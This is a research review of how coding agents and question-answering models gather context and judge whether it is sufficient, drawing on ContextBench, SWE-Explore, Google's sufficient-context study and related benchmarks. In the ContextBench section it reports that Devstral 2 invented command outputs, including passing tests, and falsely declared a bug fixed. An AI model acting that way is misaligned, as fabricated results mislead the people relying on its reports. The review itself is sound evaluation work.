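The JetBrains experiment tested one early model and counted only edited code as needed. *ContextBench*, which appeared in February 2026, tested newer models on tasks from 66 repositories, and its gold contexts also include the code that a fix depends on. It shows how much needed code the agents left out when they submitted a patch, and how much of that code they had already seen. Like the JetBrains experiment, it did not score the models' judgement of whether they had enough context.

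### How developers chose the gold contexts

ContextBench pools 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks and removes duplicates. It then favors tasks that few agents had solved and tasks whose fixes touch many files or distant parts of a project. The 1,136 remaining tasks are therefore unusually hard.

The developers traced the code behind a fix by following the functions and classes that the edited code uses, the classes it inherits from, and the data that flows through it. This took an average of about 40 minutes per task, and the finished contexts contain about 20 functions or classes on average.

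To test how much a gold context depends on the particular fix, ContextBench took 82 tasks with at least two working patches each and traced a gold context for every patch. The average Jaccard similarity between a task's contexts, which is the number of items in both divided by the number in either, was 0.95. However, the patches for each task did the same thing in slightly different code, so the result doesn't cover fixes that take another approach.

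### What the patch test can establish

The team also tested whether each gold context was sufficient by giving it to GPT-5, with no other access to the repository, and having the model write about five patches. If at least one patch passed the project's official tests, the context counted as sufficient, and a second developer then removed anything redundant. If every patch failed, two more developers, one after the other, traced the context again from scratch and repeated the test. The three developers then agreed on a final version, even if no patch had passed. Some gold contexts may therefore rest on the developers' agreement alone, and *ContextBench* doesn't report how many.

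A pass shows that GPT-5 had enough information to fix the bug, but some of that information may have come from its memory of the project. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) notes that on SWE-bench Verified, one of the four source benchmarks, models can often name the files to edit from the issue text alone. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguised the repositories in that benchmark without changing how the programs behave, and the share of tasks that models solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Repeating the patch test with part of the gold context removed would have been a useful control.

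In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control with GPT-5.4. They hid everything in a repository except selected stretches of code, then had the model write a patch. It fixed 59.7 percent of the issues when it saw the reference context and 4.7 percent when it saw random code. The model could rarely fix an issue from memory alone, although the low score may also partly reflect the difficulty of editing a faulty file it can't see.

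A failed patch test is harder to interpret. *ContextBench* argues that if even a capable model fails, the context probably lacks something. But the model may fail simply because the bug is hard. If it has a chance p of fixing the bug in one attempt with everything it needs, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | Sufficient context passes within 5 attempts | Within 15 attempts (three rounds) |
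|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% |
| 50% | 97% | almost 100% |

ContextBench selects tasks that agents seldom solve, so low values of p are realistic for many of them. On these tasks, a sufficient context could easily fail the first round. The two extra rounds reduce this problem but don't remove it.

The 40 percent failure rate in *SWE-Explore* is ambiguous in the same way. Strong agents had solved each issue in at least two runs, and the reference context consists mainly of code that the successful runs had all read. But two runs can each read enough code without reading the same code. If one run learned how a function behaves from its definition and another learned it from a file that calls it, the overlap would contain neither. A language model added back some of the code that only certain runs had read, but gaps may remain.

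The patch test also can't show that every part of a gold context is necessary, since GPT-5 might have succeeded with half of it. ContextBench therefore doesn't claim that its gold contexts are as small as possible.

### What the agents found and missed

Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the files and line ranges it had used. The scores compare this list with the gold context, so they depend on the agent's report as well as its search. ContextBench tested four models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that works through shell commands, and then GPT-5 in four more elaborate agents. All results are for a subset of 500 tasks.

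| Model and agent | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mini-SWE-agent | 0.720 | 0.665 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 0.587 | 0.752 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2, mini-SWE-agent | 0.660 | 0.693 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 40.2% |
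| GPT-5, Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 49.0% |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 49.0% |
| GPT-5, Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 51.2% |

Even the best setup left out more than a quarter of the needed files on average. The elaborate agents did not clearly beat the simple one. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, solved 20 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent with the same model, but a gap of that size among 500 tasks could be due to chance. Results also vary between runs. When Sam-Bodden sent identical prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, with the randomness setting at zero, the outcome changed for 6 of 70 bugs.

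*ContextBench* concludes that all the models favor recall over precision, but its own scores contradict this. It measures both for four models at three levels (files, blocks such as functions and classes, and lines), and precision is higher in seven of the 12 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 score higher on precision than on recall at every level, and GPT-5 does so for files. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher on recall at every level. The conclusion fits the comparison of five agents better, where recall is higher in 13 of 15 cases, but all five agents used GPT-5.

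The models also searched in different ways. In the table below, the total is the number of steps times the average number of lines per step, so it is approximate and counts repeated lines more than once.

| Model | Retrieval steps per task | Lines per step | Total lines | Average share already seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119 | about 700 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 30 | about 430 | 71% |
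| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26 | about 200 | 56% |
| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12 | about 270 | 67% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro read about 200 lines per task, while the gold contexts average about 460. It therefore often stopped before reading everything it needed, and it solved the fewest tasks. An agent can also take many steps and still read little code. Devstral 2 took three times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro but read only slightly more, because it opened about 12 lines at a time and had already seen most of them.

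In one case, the search failed at the start. Django reported error E028 when two models used the same database table. Agentless, which picks files first and then narrows to the lines to edit, chose ten files, including five from the folder that defines models, but missed the file that raises the error. Its later stages looked only inside the chosen files. Tracing the error code to its source would have led to the right file.

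### Needed code that agents saw but did not list

An agent may leave needed code off its final list because it never opened it, or because it opened it and didn't count it as used. *ContextBench* measures the second case as "usage drop". If S is everything the agent opened, C its final list and G the gold context, then

Usage drop = 1 − |C ∩ G| / |S ∩ G|

The drop was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. So Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than two fifths of the needed code it had opened.

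Dividing recall by one minus the drop gives a rough estimate of how much needed code each model had seen. *ContextBench* doesn't state whether the reported drops are for files, blocks or lines. If they are for lines, the needed code divides up approximately as follows:

| Model | Listed | Seen but not listed | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 14% | 27% |
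| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 31% | 28% |

By this estimate, Devstral 2 opened about as much of the needed code as GPT-5 did, and its recall was lower mostly because it left some of that code off the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened less of the needed code and also left some of what it opened off the list. Better searching would help with code a model never saw, but not with code it saw and disregarded.

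ContextBench treats the drop as a sign that agents fail to use what they find, and suggests that this explains some of the unsolved tasks. This is plausible but unproven. Code that an agent has read normally stays in its context, so it can influence the patch without appearing on the list. An agent might also read a function, see that it needs no change and reasonably leave it out. Researchers could test whether the unlisted code mattered by removing it from the context and checking whether the patch gets worse.

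Devstral 2's scores need extra caution. In one Django task, it put 107 commands in a single reply, although the harness allowed only one at a time, and invented their results, including passing tests. When the harness rejected the reply, the model declared the bug fixed and submitted its work. ContextBench suggests that the model may have seen some benchmark tasks in training, or that its training may have used a different reply format.

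### A wider standard than in 2024

Suppose a fix edits one file and depends on code in three others. The two standards would score the same searches very differently:

| Files the agent collects | Precision and recall, edited code only | Precision and recall, wider gold context |
|---|---|---|
| The edited file | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.25 |
| All four files | 0.25 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

An agent that stops as soon as it finds the place to edit gets a perfect score under the JetBrains standard, but its lower recall under the wider standard shows that it may have stopped too early. The two standards differ by about as much on real tasks as in this example. In *SWE-Explore*, the average fix modifies 1.4 files, while the reference context covers 4.3.

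GPT-5's file recall of 0.68 is not directly comparable with the figure of about one half for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, because GPT-5 had more files to find for each task and the tasks were harder. The improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two numbers.

Even broad reference contexts differ in size. Those in *SWE-Explore* average 1,578 lines, more than three times as many as those in *ContextBench*, although both cover about four files per task. Agents often read long stretches of a file at once, while the developers marked only the parts they considered necessary. Line recall depends heavily on whether the needed context is defined as what agents read or what developers marked.

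The evidence is mixed on whether the additional code leads to more fixes. When Sam-Bodden added an outline of the rest of each file to the code to be edited, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 23 of the 70 bugs, compared with 25 without it. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) found that additional files or functions generally helped models fix bugs, while additional lines around the bug often hindered them. That result supports including definitions from other files in a gold context, but not large amounts of text near the edit.

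Agents that can search for themselves may gain less from being given more code. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a package of up to 1,000 lines of code related to the issue. Most of the models issued 18 to 34 percent fewer read and search commands, but they did not solve measurably more issues. Even giving agents the correct edit locations raised the share solved by only 5.8 percentage points, which could be chance. In *SWE-Explore*, where the model saw only the selected code, the selection mattered far more. GPT-5.4 fixed 12.7 percent of the issues with code chosen by a keyword search and 59.3 percent with code chosen by the best agent. Incomplete context does less harm when the agent can look for what is missing, provided it notices that something is missing.

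### Newer agents that stop without a needed file

In March 2026, ContextBench's leaderboard still listed only the original four models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to theirs, first models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and then later ones.

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, July 2026) is a benchmark of 345 tasks in which an agent must find the existing files it needs to read next. These might be tests for a changed feature, files behind a reviewer's comment, files that cause a test to fail, or other files that an edit affects. A file that the task names as the starting point doesn't count as found.

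Agents were recorded on 287 of these tasks, and one using GPT-5.4-mini opened none of the files labeled as needed on 35 percent of them. For OpenAI's Codex, the share was 27 percent with GPT-5.4 and 29 percent with GPT-5.5. Some of the unlabeled files the agents opened may also have been useful, but many of the labeled ones could have been found by searching. In about 60 percent of the tasks where Codex with GPT-5.4 opened no labeled file, a search tool based on text similarity ranked at least one among its top 20 results.

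Qin and Xie also ran a 45-task pilot to see how the starting context affects the search. GPT-5.5 could list folders, search, read files and submit up to three files, with a limit of 16 tool calls. It began with no files, random unneeded files, or the gold files.

| Starting context | Tasks in which the agent reached a needed file | Tool calls | F1 of submitted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 3.7 | 0.32 |
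| Random files | 73% | 8.5 | 0.34 |
| Gold files | 100% (given at the start) | 4.2 | 0.63 |

With no starting files, the agent used fewer than four of its 16 calls and reached a needed file in only about half the tasks. Starting with useless files made it search longer. It then reached a needed file in 12 tasks where it had previously failed, but failed in two where it had succeeded. An imbalance that large would arise by chance only about once in 80 times. The agent had evidently been stopping too early in some of these tasks, since its tools could find a needed file if it kept searching. But the extra searching barely improved its choice of files to submit, so it often failed to recognize that a file it had found was needed.

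Giving the agent the gold files at the start nearly doubled its F1, but it still made about four calls and did not simply submit those files. In eight of the 45 tasks, its final selection was worse than when it had started with nothing. The agent wasn't told that the files were sufficient. Each condition had only one run per task, so small differences between conditions mean little.

### Issues with no file to find

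Sometimes the right conclusion is that the repository doesn't contain the answer. Qin and Xie included 50 real issues of this kind, which the project's maintainers had traced to outside software, an external service or a user's mistake. In one, a user of pytest, a testing tool, reported a Windows crash caused by a defect in Python itself. The benchmark also has 32 artificial cases that pair an issue with the wrong repository.

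They tested whether search tools could abstain on these cases by returning nothing when their best match scored below a threshold. They set each threshold on some repositories and tested it on others. One keyword method rejected all 32 artificial cases but only 34 percent of the real ones. An issue about the wrong project is easy to spot because little in the repository matches it, whereas the pytest issue matched plenty of pytest code.

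A search succeeds if it returns a needed file among the top 20 results, or if it returns nothing when there is no file to find. The following results use thresholds set without the artificial cases.

| Search method | Returned results when a needed file existed | Returned nothing when none existed | Success without a threshold | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and file paths | 42% | 58% | 50% | 29% |
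| BM25, a standard keyword ranking | 19% | 98% | 46% | 22% |
| Jina, a text-similarity model | 38% | 94% | 49% | 33% |

All three methods did worse with a threshold because they rejected too many issues that had a needed file. This happened partly because Qin and Xie gave equal weight to issues with and without a needed file when choosing the thresholds, although those with one were seven times as common. A more lenient threshold would have rejected fewer of them, but the first method's scores were almost useless for telling the two kinds of issue apart.

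A match score measures relevance, so it is little help in judging whether a repository contains the answer. An agent could do better by reading the code and tracing the error to its source. Qin and Xie did not run their agents on these 82 cases, so it is unknown whether the agents would abstain or edit a file with nothing wrong in it.

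## Google's study of sufficient context in question answering

The coding experiments scored the context agents collected, but not the models' judgments of whether it was enough. Joren and colleagues, most of them at Google, scored such judgments directly. They gave a model a question with a finished set of passages and asked whether the passages were sufficient. The best setup matched human labels 93 percent of the time, which is the strongest evidence that models can judge context already collected for them. Later studies used the same prompt on harder questions, and some of their scores were below 70 percent.

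### A definition that needs no known answer

The study concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages for a question and a language model answers from them. If Q is the question and C the context, then

(Q, C) has sufficient context ⇔ there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C

"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so if the question is about someone's birthplace, A′ must be a place. The definition does not mention the correct answer, which nobody knows while a real system is running. Entailment, an older test, checks whether a given answer follows from the passages. A context that entails an answer is sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the correct answer. For example, a web page that gives the wrong birthplace is still sufficient.

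Some cases are harder to label, such as those where the reader has to combine several facts to reach the answer. The context is sufficient only if it states all the facts needed. For example, a context that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York does not show where Bob was born. It would be sufficient if it also stated that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

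Either the question or the context can be ambiguous. Suppose someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the passages mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. But if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, since it indicates that Paris, France is meant.

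The formal definition does not fully explain the Ali case. France is a plausible answer given "Ali lives in Paris", so a literal reading would make the context sufficient. Joren and colleagues' informal description is stricter, requiring a "definitive" answer and counting inconclusive or contradictory information as insufficient. They also treat a question about the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain* differently from the similar Mia question. They list its context as insufficient because nothing indicates which cast member is meant. Even people who know the definition might therefore disagree about whether some contexts are sufficient.

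### The judge test

For the test, human experts labeled 115 question-context pairs from four question-answering collections. Joren and colleagues made the set difficult by including insufficient contexts that were closely related to the question and often mentioned the person or thing it asked about.

Their prompt has the model list and answer the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic. The model then explains its conclusion and gives a label of 1 or 0. One version of the prompt includes a worked example, which asks when the publisher of Roald Dahl's railway safety guide ceased to exist. The passages name the publisher, the British Railways Board, and give its last year as 2001, so the label is 1.

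The error counts below are reconstructed from the published precision and recall, which fit 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient contexts.

| Method | Needs the known answer? | Accuracy | Insufficient contexts accepted | Sufficient contexts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
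| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Searching the context for the answer's text | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

Gemini outperformed both methods that were given the known answer. FLAMe can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it judged each context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if any chunk was. This procedure cannot identify a sufficient context when the answer depends on facts in two different chunks.

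With only 115 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for Gemini's accuracy runs from about 87 to 96 percent. Gemini accepted an insufficient context in 4 of 53 cases, an error that would make an agent relying on it stop too early. The true rate of this error could be anywhere from about 3 to 18 percent. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) write in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that the team improved the prompt before measuring its accuracy. If the team used the same 115 pairs for both, the 93 percent figure is somewhat optimistic.

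### Judging correctly and answering anyway

Joren and colleagues also had models answer questions with human-labeled contexts. When the context was insufficient, the models responded as follows:

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
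| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled fewer than one in ten insufficient contexts as sufficient when prompted to judge them. But it still answered half of the questions that came with such contexts, and most of those answers were wrong. A separate check for sufficient context can therefore help even when the same model does both the checking and the answering.

Even when the context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers in 14.3 percent of cases and Gemma in 25.4 percent.

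The team then studied three larger benchmarks. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue mostly require combining facts from several passages. These had no human sufficiency labels, so Gemini supplied them. It judged the context sufficient for 77.4 percent of the FreshQA questions and about 44 percent of the questions in each of the other two. The models gave correct answers at these rates:

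| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

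Models also abstained less when given any context. The share of questions on which Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained fell from 100 to 18.6 percent, and Claude's fell from 84.1 to 52 percent. GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Joren and colleagues suggest that having context makes models more confident. But some of the fall is desirable, because a model should abstain less when the passages contain the answer.

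Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient context. The questions in the second group may have been harder, but a gap this large suggests that incomplete passages made Gemma more likely to answer when it should have abstained.

### Why models are often right without enough context

Joren and colleagues report that the larger models answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They think most of these answers came from the models' training. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 48 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any passages. But after the team removed the questions that models could answer from memory, the models still got some right with insufficient context.

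Some of these successes were lucky guesses. A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a question about which of two bands has more members is not much harder to guess. In other cases, the model filled in what was missing from the passages. One question depended on which character's series the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belonged to. The passages described the game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game was about Mickey Mouse.

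The judge's errors may explain more of the correct answers on contexts rated insufficient than Joren and colleagues suggest. They used the answerable part of MuSiQue, whose makers supply 20 passages per question, including those that support the answer. Nearly all of these contexts should therefore be sufficient, but Gemini rated 55.4 percent of them insufficient. The team had cut the contexts to 6,000 tokens, which could have removed some supporting passages, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. If many of the rejected contexts did contain the answer, models could have found it there without having to remember or guess it.

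On the human-labeled pairs, which avoid this problem, models answered correctly in only 8 to 23 percent of cases with insufficient context. Those questions were also selected to depend on the context, so this result alone does not show how much of the higher figure comes from bad labels.

### Combining the label with the model's confidence

A simple gate would withhold an answer whenever the judge finds the context insufficient. On MuSiQue, this would have cost GPT-4o almost half of its correct answers:

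| Judge's label | Questions per 100 | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o wrong or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 45 | 37 | 8 |
| Insufficient | 55 | 34 | 21 |

The gate would withhold 34 correct answers to prevent at most 21 wrong ones. Those correct answers would be lost whether the model knew them, guessed them or found them in passages that the judge had wrongly rejected. On the human-labeled pairs, however, the same gate would have helped Gemini 1.5 Pro by preventing about four wrong answers for every correct one it withheld.

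Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the answering model's confidence. For the commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the higher probability. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether each was correct. They took the sufficiency label from FLAMe because it needed less compute than Gemini.

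They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. With s for the label (1 or 0) and p for the confidence, it has the form

P(wrong answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁s + b₂p))

The weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from past examples. The system abstains when the estimated risk exceeds a limit that its operators set. A stricter limit lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, but raises selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct.

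When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70 percent of HotpotQA questions, combining the sufficiency label with confidence raised accuracy on those answers by more than 5 percentage points over confidence alone. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the gain exceeded 10 points when the system answered only the highest-confidence questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4 percent of the time, the label added nothing because its fitted weight was zero.

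Training a model to abstain worked less well. The team fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. The model's abstention rate fell from 11.8 to 2.2 percent, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 74.8 percent. Training without any "I don't know" answers reduced abstention to zero, so the replaced answers had a small effect but didn't offset the rest of the training.

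### The same prompt on harder questions

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ran the Google prompt, including its worked example, on GPT-4o. They first removed questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory, since a model might not notice that the context lacks information it already knows. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, ran the prompt on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna.

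Chen and colleagues scored each sufficient context against an insufficient counterpart. A pair earns 1 point if the judge accepts only the sufficient context, 0 if it accepts only the insufficient one, and half a point if it gives both the same label. The average is

Score = ½ + ½ × (share of sufficient contexts accepted − share of insufficient contexts accepted)

Guessing scores 0.5, and Gemini's result on the Google pairs works out at 0.93. The scores are therefore roughly comparable with accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each kind.

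| Test | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 115 pairs | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | GPT-4o | 88% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 84% |
| MuSiQue, answerable questions with passages removed from some contexts | GPT-4o | 65% |
| MuSiQue, full set | GPT-4o | 59% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | GPT-4o | 59% |
| New Wikipedia articles | GPT-6 Luna | 86% |
| MuSiQue, full set | GPT-6 Luna | 79% |
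| NeoQA, invented news | GPT-6 Luna | 68% |

The two results on the full MuSiQue set suggest that newer models judge better, although the studies selected their questions differently. NeoQA shows that the problem remains. It uses invented news events so that no model could know the answers, and each question comes with up to 120 articles. The insufficient version lacks at least one needed article but keeps others about the same events. Chen and colleagues shortened every passage to 1,600 characters, which may have removed some evidence and lowered the scores.

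The way researchers construct insufficient contexts can also make a test too easy. Chen and colleagues tried a crude rule on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The rule counted how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. It scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were about something other than the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written them about that passage. Jain and Garimella created their insufficient HotpotQA contexts by removing the supporting passages. The remaining text may contain little about the question's subject, so the 84 percent could partly reflect how easy such gaps are to notice.

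GPT-4o also struggled with questions that require an inference. One asked for the purpose of a business grant, and the context described a scheme that let local authorities keep part of a business tax. The judge called the context insufficient because it never labeled this as the grant's purpose.

Jain and Garimella's alternative method first identifies what information might be missing, then checks whether it is. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, describes the missing information five times. Software compares the descriptions by meaning and picks the one most similar to the rest. GPT-4o then looks for that information in the passages, and the context counts as sufficient only if GPT-4o finds it.

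This raised accuracy from 65 to 72 percent on the answerable MuSiQue questions and from 59 to 72 percent on the full set. The method uses six model calls instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the repeated attempts. The attempts often disagreed. One question was how much Metallica earned from a tour, and the context was a report that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million because of the tour. One run rated the report sufficient, and another did not because the total might include other income.

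The method did worse than the Google prompt on two benchmarks that accept only explicit statements. On one of them, FaithEval, it scored 58 percent, compared with 78 percent for the Google prompt. Its checker was too lenient. For example, it might accept a passage saying that a chief executive would step down next year as enough to answer a question about the date. Accuracy rose to 90 percent after Jain and Garimella told the checker to reject inferences. They made that change after analyzing the errors on these benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on new material. A single accuracy figure for judging sufficiency doesn't show how strict the labels were.

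### Partly covered questions and conflicting evidence

Joren and colleagues label a context as either sufficient or insufficient, so one that covers two of three points counts as insufficient. The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (Zhang and Wu, 2026) has five levels. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), one level covers partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. Zhang and Wu found that models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no fact-checking system in one shared competition scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

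In November 2026, Mohammadi tested partial coverage with 30 cases, each with a three-part question. One question asked whether a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. The reference text covered one, two or all three parts. He tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without an instruction to answer only from the reference text and to point out any part it did not cover.

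| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim, no instruction | 71% | 90% |
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim, with the instruction | 0% | 6% |
| Covered parts left unanswered, with the instruction | 0% | 7% |

The models still made some errors on the parts that the text covered, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". The model that scored the replies often missed such exaggerations. Claude Haiku 4.5 found an added claim in 2 percent of the answers it had given about covered parts under the instruction. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found one in 17 percent of the same answers. The pilot is small, and one person wrote both the cases and the scoring rules.

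Telling models to abstain was much less effective in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of the questions with insufficient context. The kind of information missing probably explains part of the difference. In Mohammadi's cases, a short text omitted a whole topic that the question named. Many of Chen and colleagues' contexts covered the right people and events but lacked one fact, which is harder to notice.

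Chen and colleagues then used RINSE, their own lightweight sufficiency check, as a gate in front of the 12 models. RINSE combines three small scorers, one of which uses a model's internal activations. With the gate, the models' answer rate fell from 63.6 to 51.1 percent when the context was insufficient, but also from 86.1 to 78.3 percent when it was sufficient. RINSE scored higher on average than GPT-6 Luna at distinguishing sufficient from insufficient context, but it still let through most of the insufficient cases that the models would have answered without it.

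### How far the result carries over to code

None of these studies tested code, where the definition is harder to apply. For a question about a birthplace, a judge can check whether the passages offer a place, but almost any relevant function can suggest a plausible patch for a bug report. In the Django time-zone case, the MySQL code was enough to write a reasonable patch, so it would be sufficient context under a literal reading of the definition, even though SQLite and Oracle needed the same repair.

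The Google prompt also depends on breaking the question into smaller ones. To find out when the director of *Parasite* was born, a reader needs the director's name and then a birth date. A bug report seldom shows so clearly what information the fix will require. In the Requests case, the agent needed to read a class's constructor only because it had decided to use that class, and nothing in the issue would have indicated that the constructor needed checking.

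Code tasks also need more pieces of context. The gold contexts in *ContextBench* average about 20 functions or classes across four files, while MuSiQue questions combine at most four facts. NeoQA is probably the closest of these tests to a coding task, because it supplies many documents about the same events and may leave out only one that matters. GPT-6 Luna's 68 percent on NeoQA is therefore a better, though still indirect, guide to coding tasks than Gemini's 93 percent.

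Repeated checks would cause trouble even if the 93 percent carried over. An agent that checks its context after every round gives the judge several chances to accept an insufficient one. If the judge does so 7.5 percent of the time, as Gemini did, and its errors are independent, the chance of stopping too early within five insufficient rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.075)⁵ ≈ 32%

Errors on the same task are probably related, since a model that detects that a file is missing in one round is likely to do so in the next. The real risk would then be lower than 32 percent, but still higher than in a single check.

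In one respect, a sufficiency check suits code better than question answering. The simple gate worked badly on MuSiQue because GPT-4o so often answered correctly when the judge rated the context insufficient. A model is much less likely to produce a working patch than a correct answer by luck or from memory. In *SWE-Explore*, GPT-5.4 fixed only 4.7 percent of issues when given random code from the repository, so holding back a patch until the context is sufficient would prevent few correct fixes. A coding agent can also search again after a negative verdict, so a mistaken verdict may lead only to an extra search.

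## Reading sufficiency from a model's internal activations

Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly labeled most insufficient contexts when Google's researchers asked it to judge them, but it often answered from such contexts anyway. A model's replies can therefore leave out information that the model has. Some researchers instead look for signs of sufficiency in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text.

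### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and each produces a shorter list. All these numbers are called activations.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for sufficiency, researchers run the model on many contexts labeled as sufficient or insufficient, record the activations at a chosen point, and fit a weight for each activation value. A typical probe is a logistic regression, which Google's researchers also used to estimate the risk of a wrong answer. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe does better than chance on new examples, the activations contain information related to sufficiency.

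### Ending the reading early

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used probes to decide when a model should stop reading a text. The model reads the text in ten equal pieces. After each piece, a classifier estimates whether the text so far is enough to answer the question. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the model stops reading and answers.

For training, the team labeled the text insufficient up to the piece containing the answer and sufficient from that piece on. If a question required several facts, they labeled the text sufficient only once the last fact appeared. They probed every attention head and kept the five whose probes were most accurate. The final classifier averages the estimates of four small models trained on those heads.

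The six test datasets included questions with the answer in one passage, questions that require combining several facts, and synthetic questions about code. For comparison, Xie and colleagues asked each model after every piece whether it had enough information. The table shows the F1 score for detecting sufficient text, then the share of questions answered correctly in the shorter version of the datasets.

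| Model | F1, asking the model | F1, probe | Correct, full text | Correct, asking the model | Correct, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.6 | 88.3 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 | 37.2% | 30.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3 | 87.2 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
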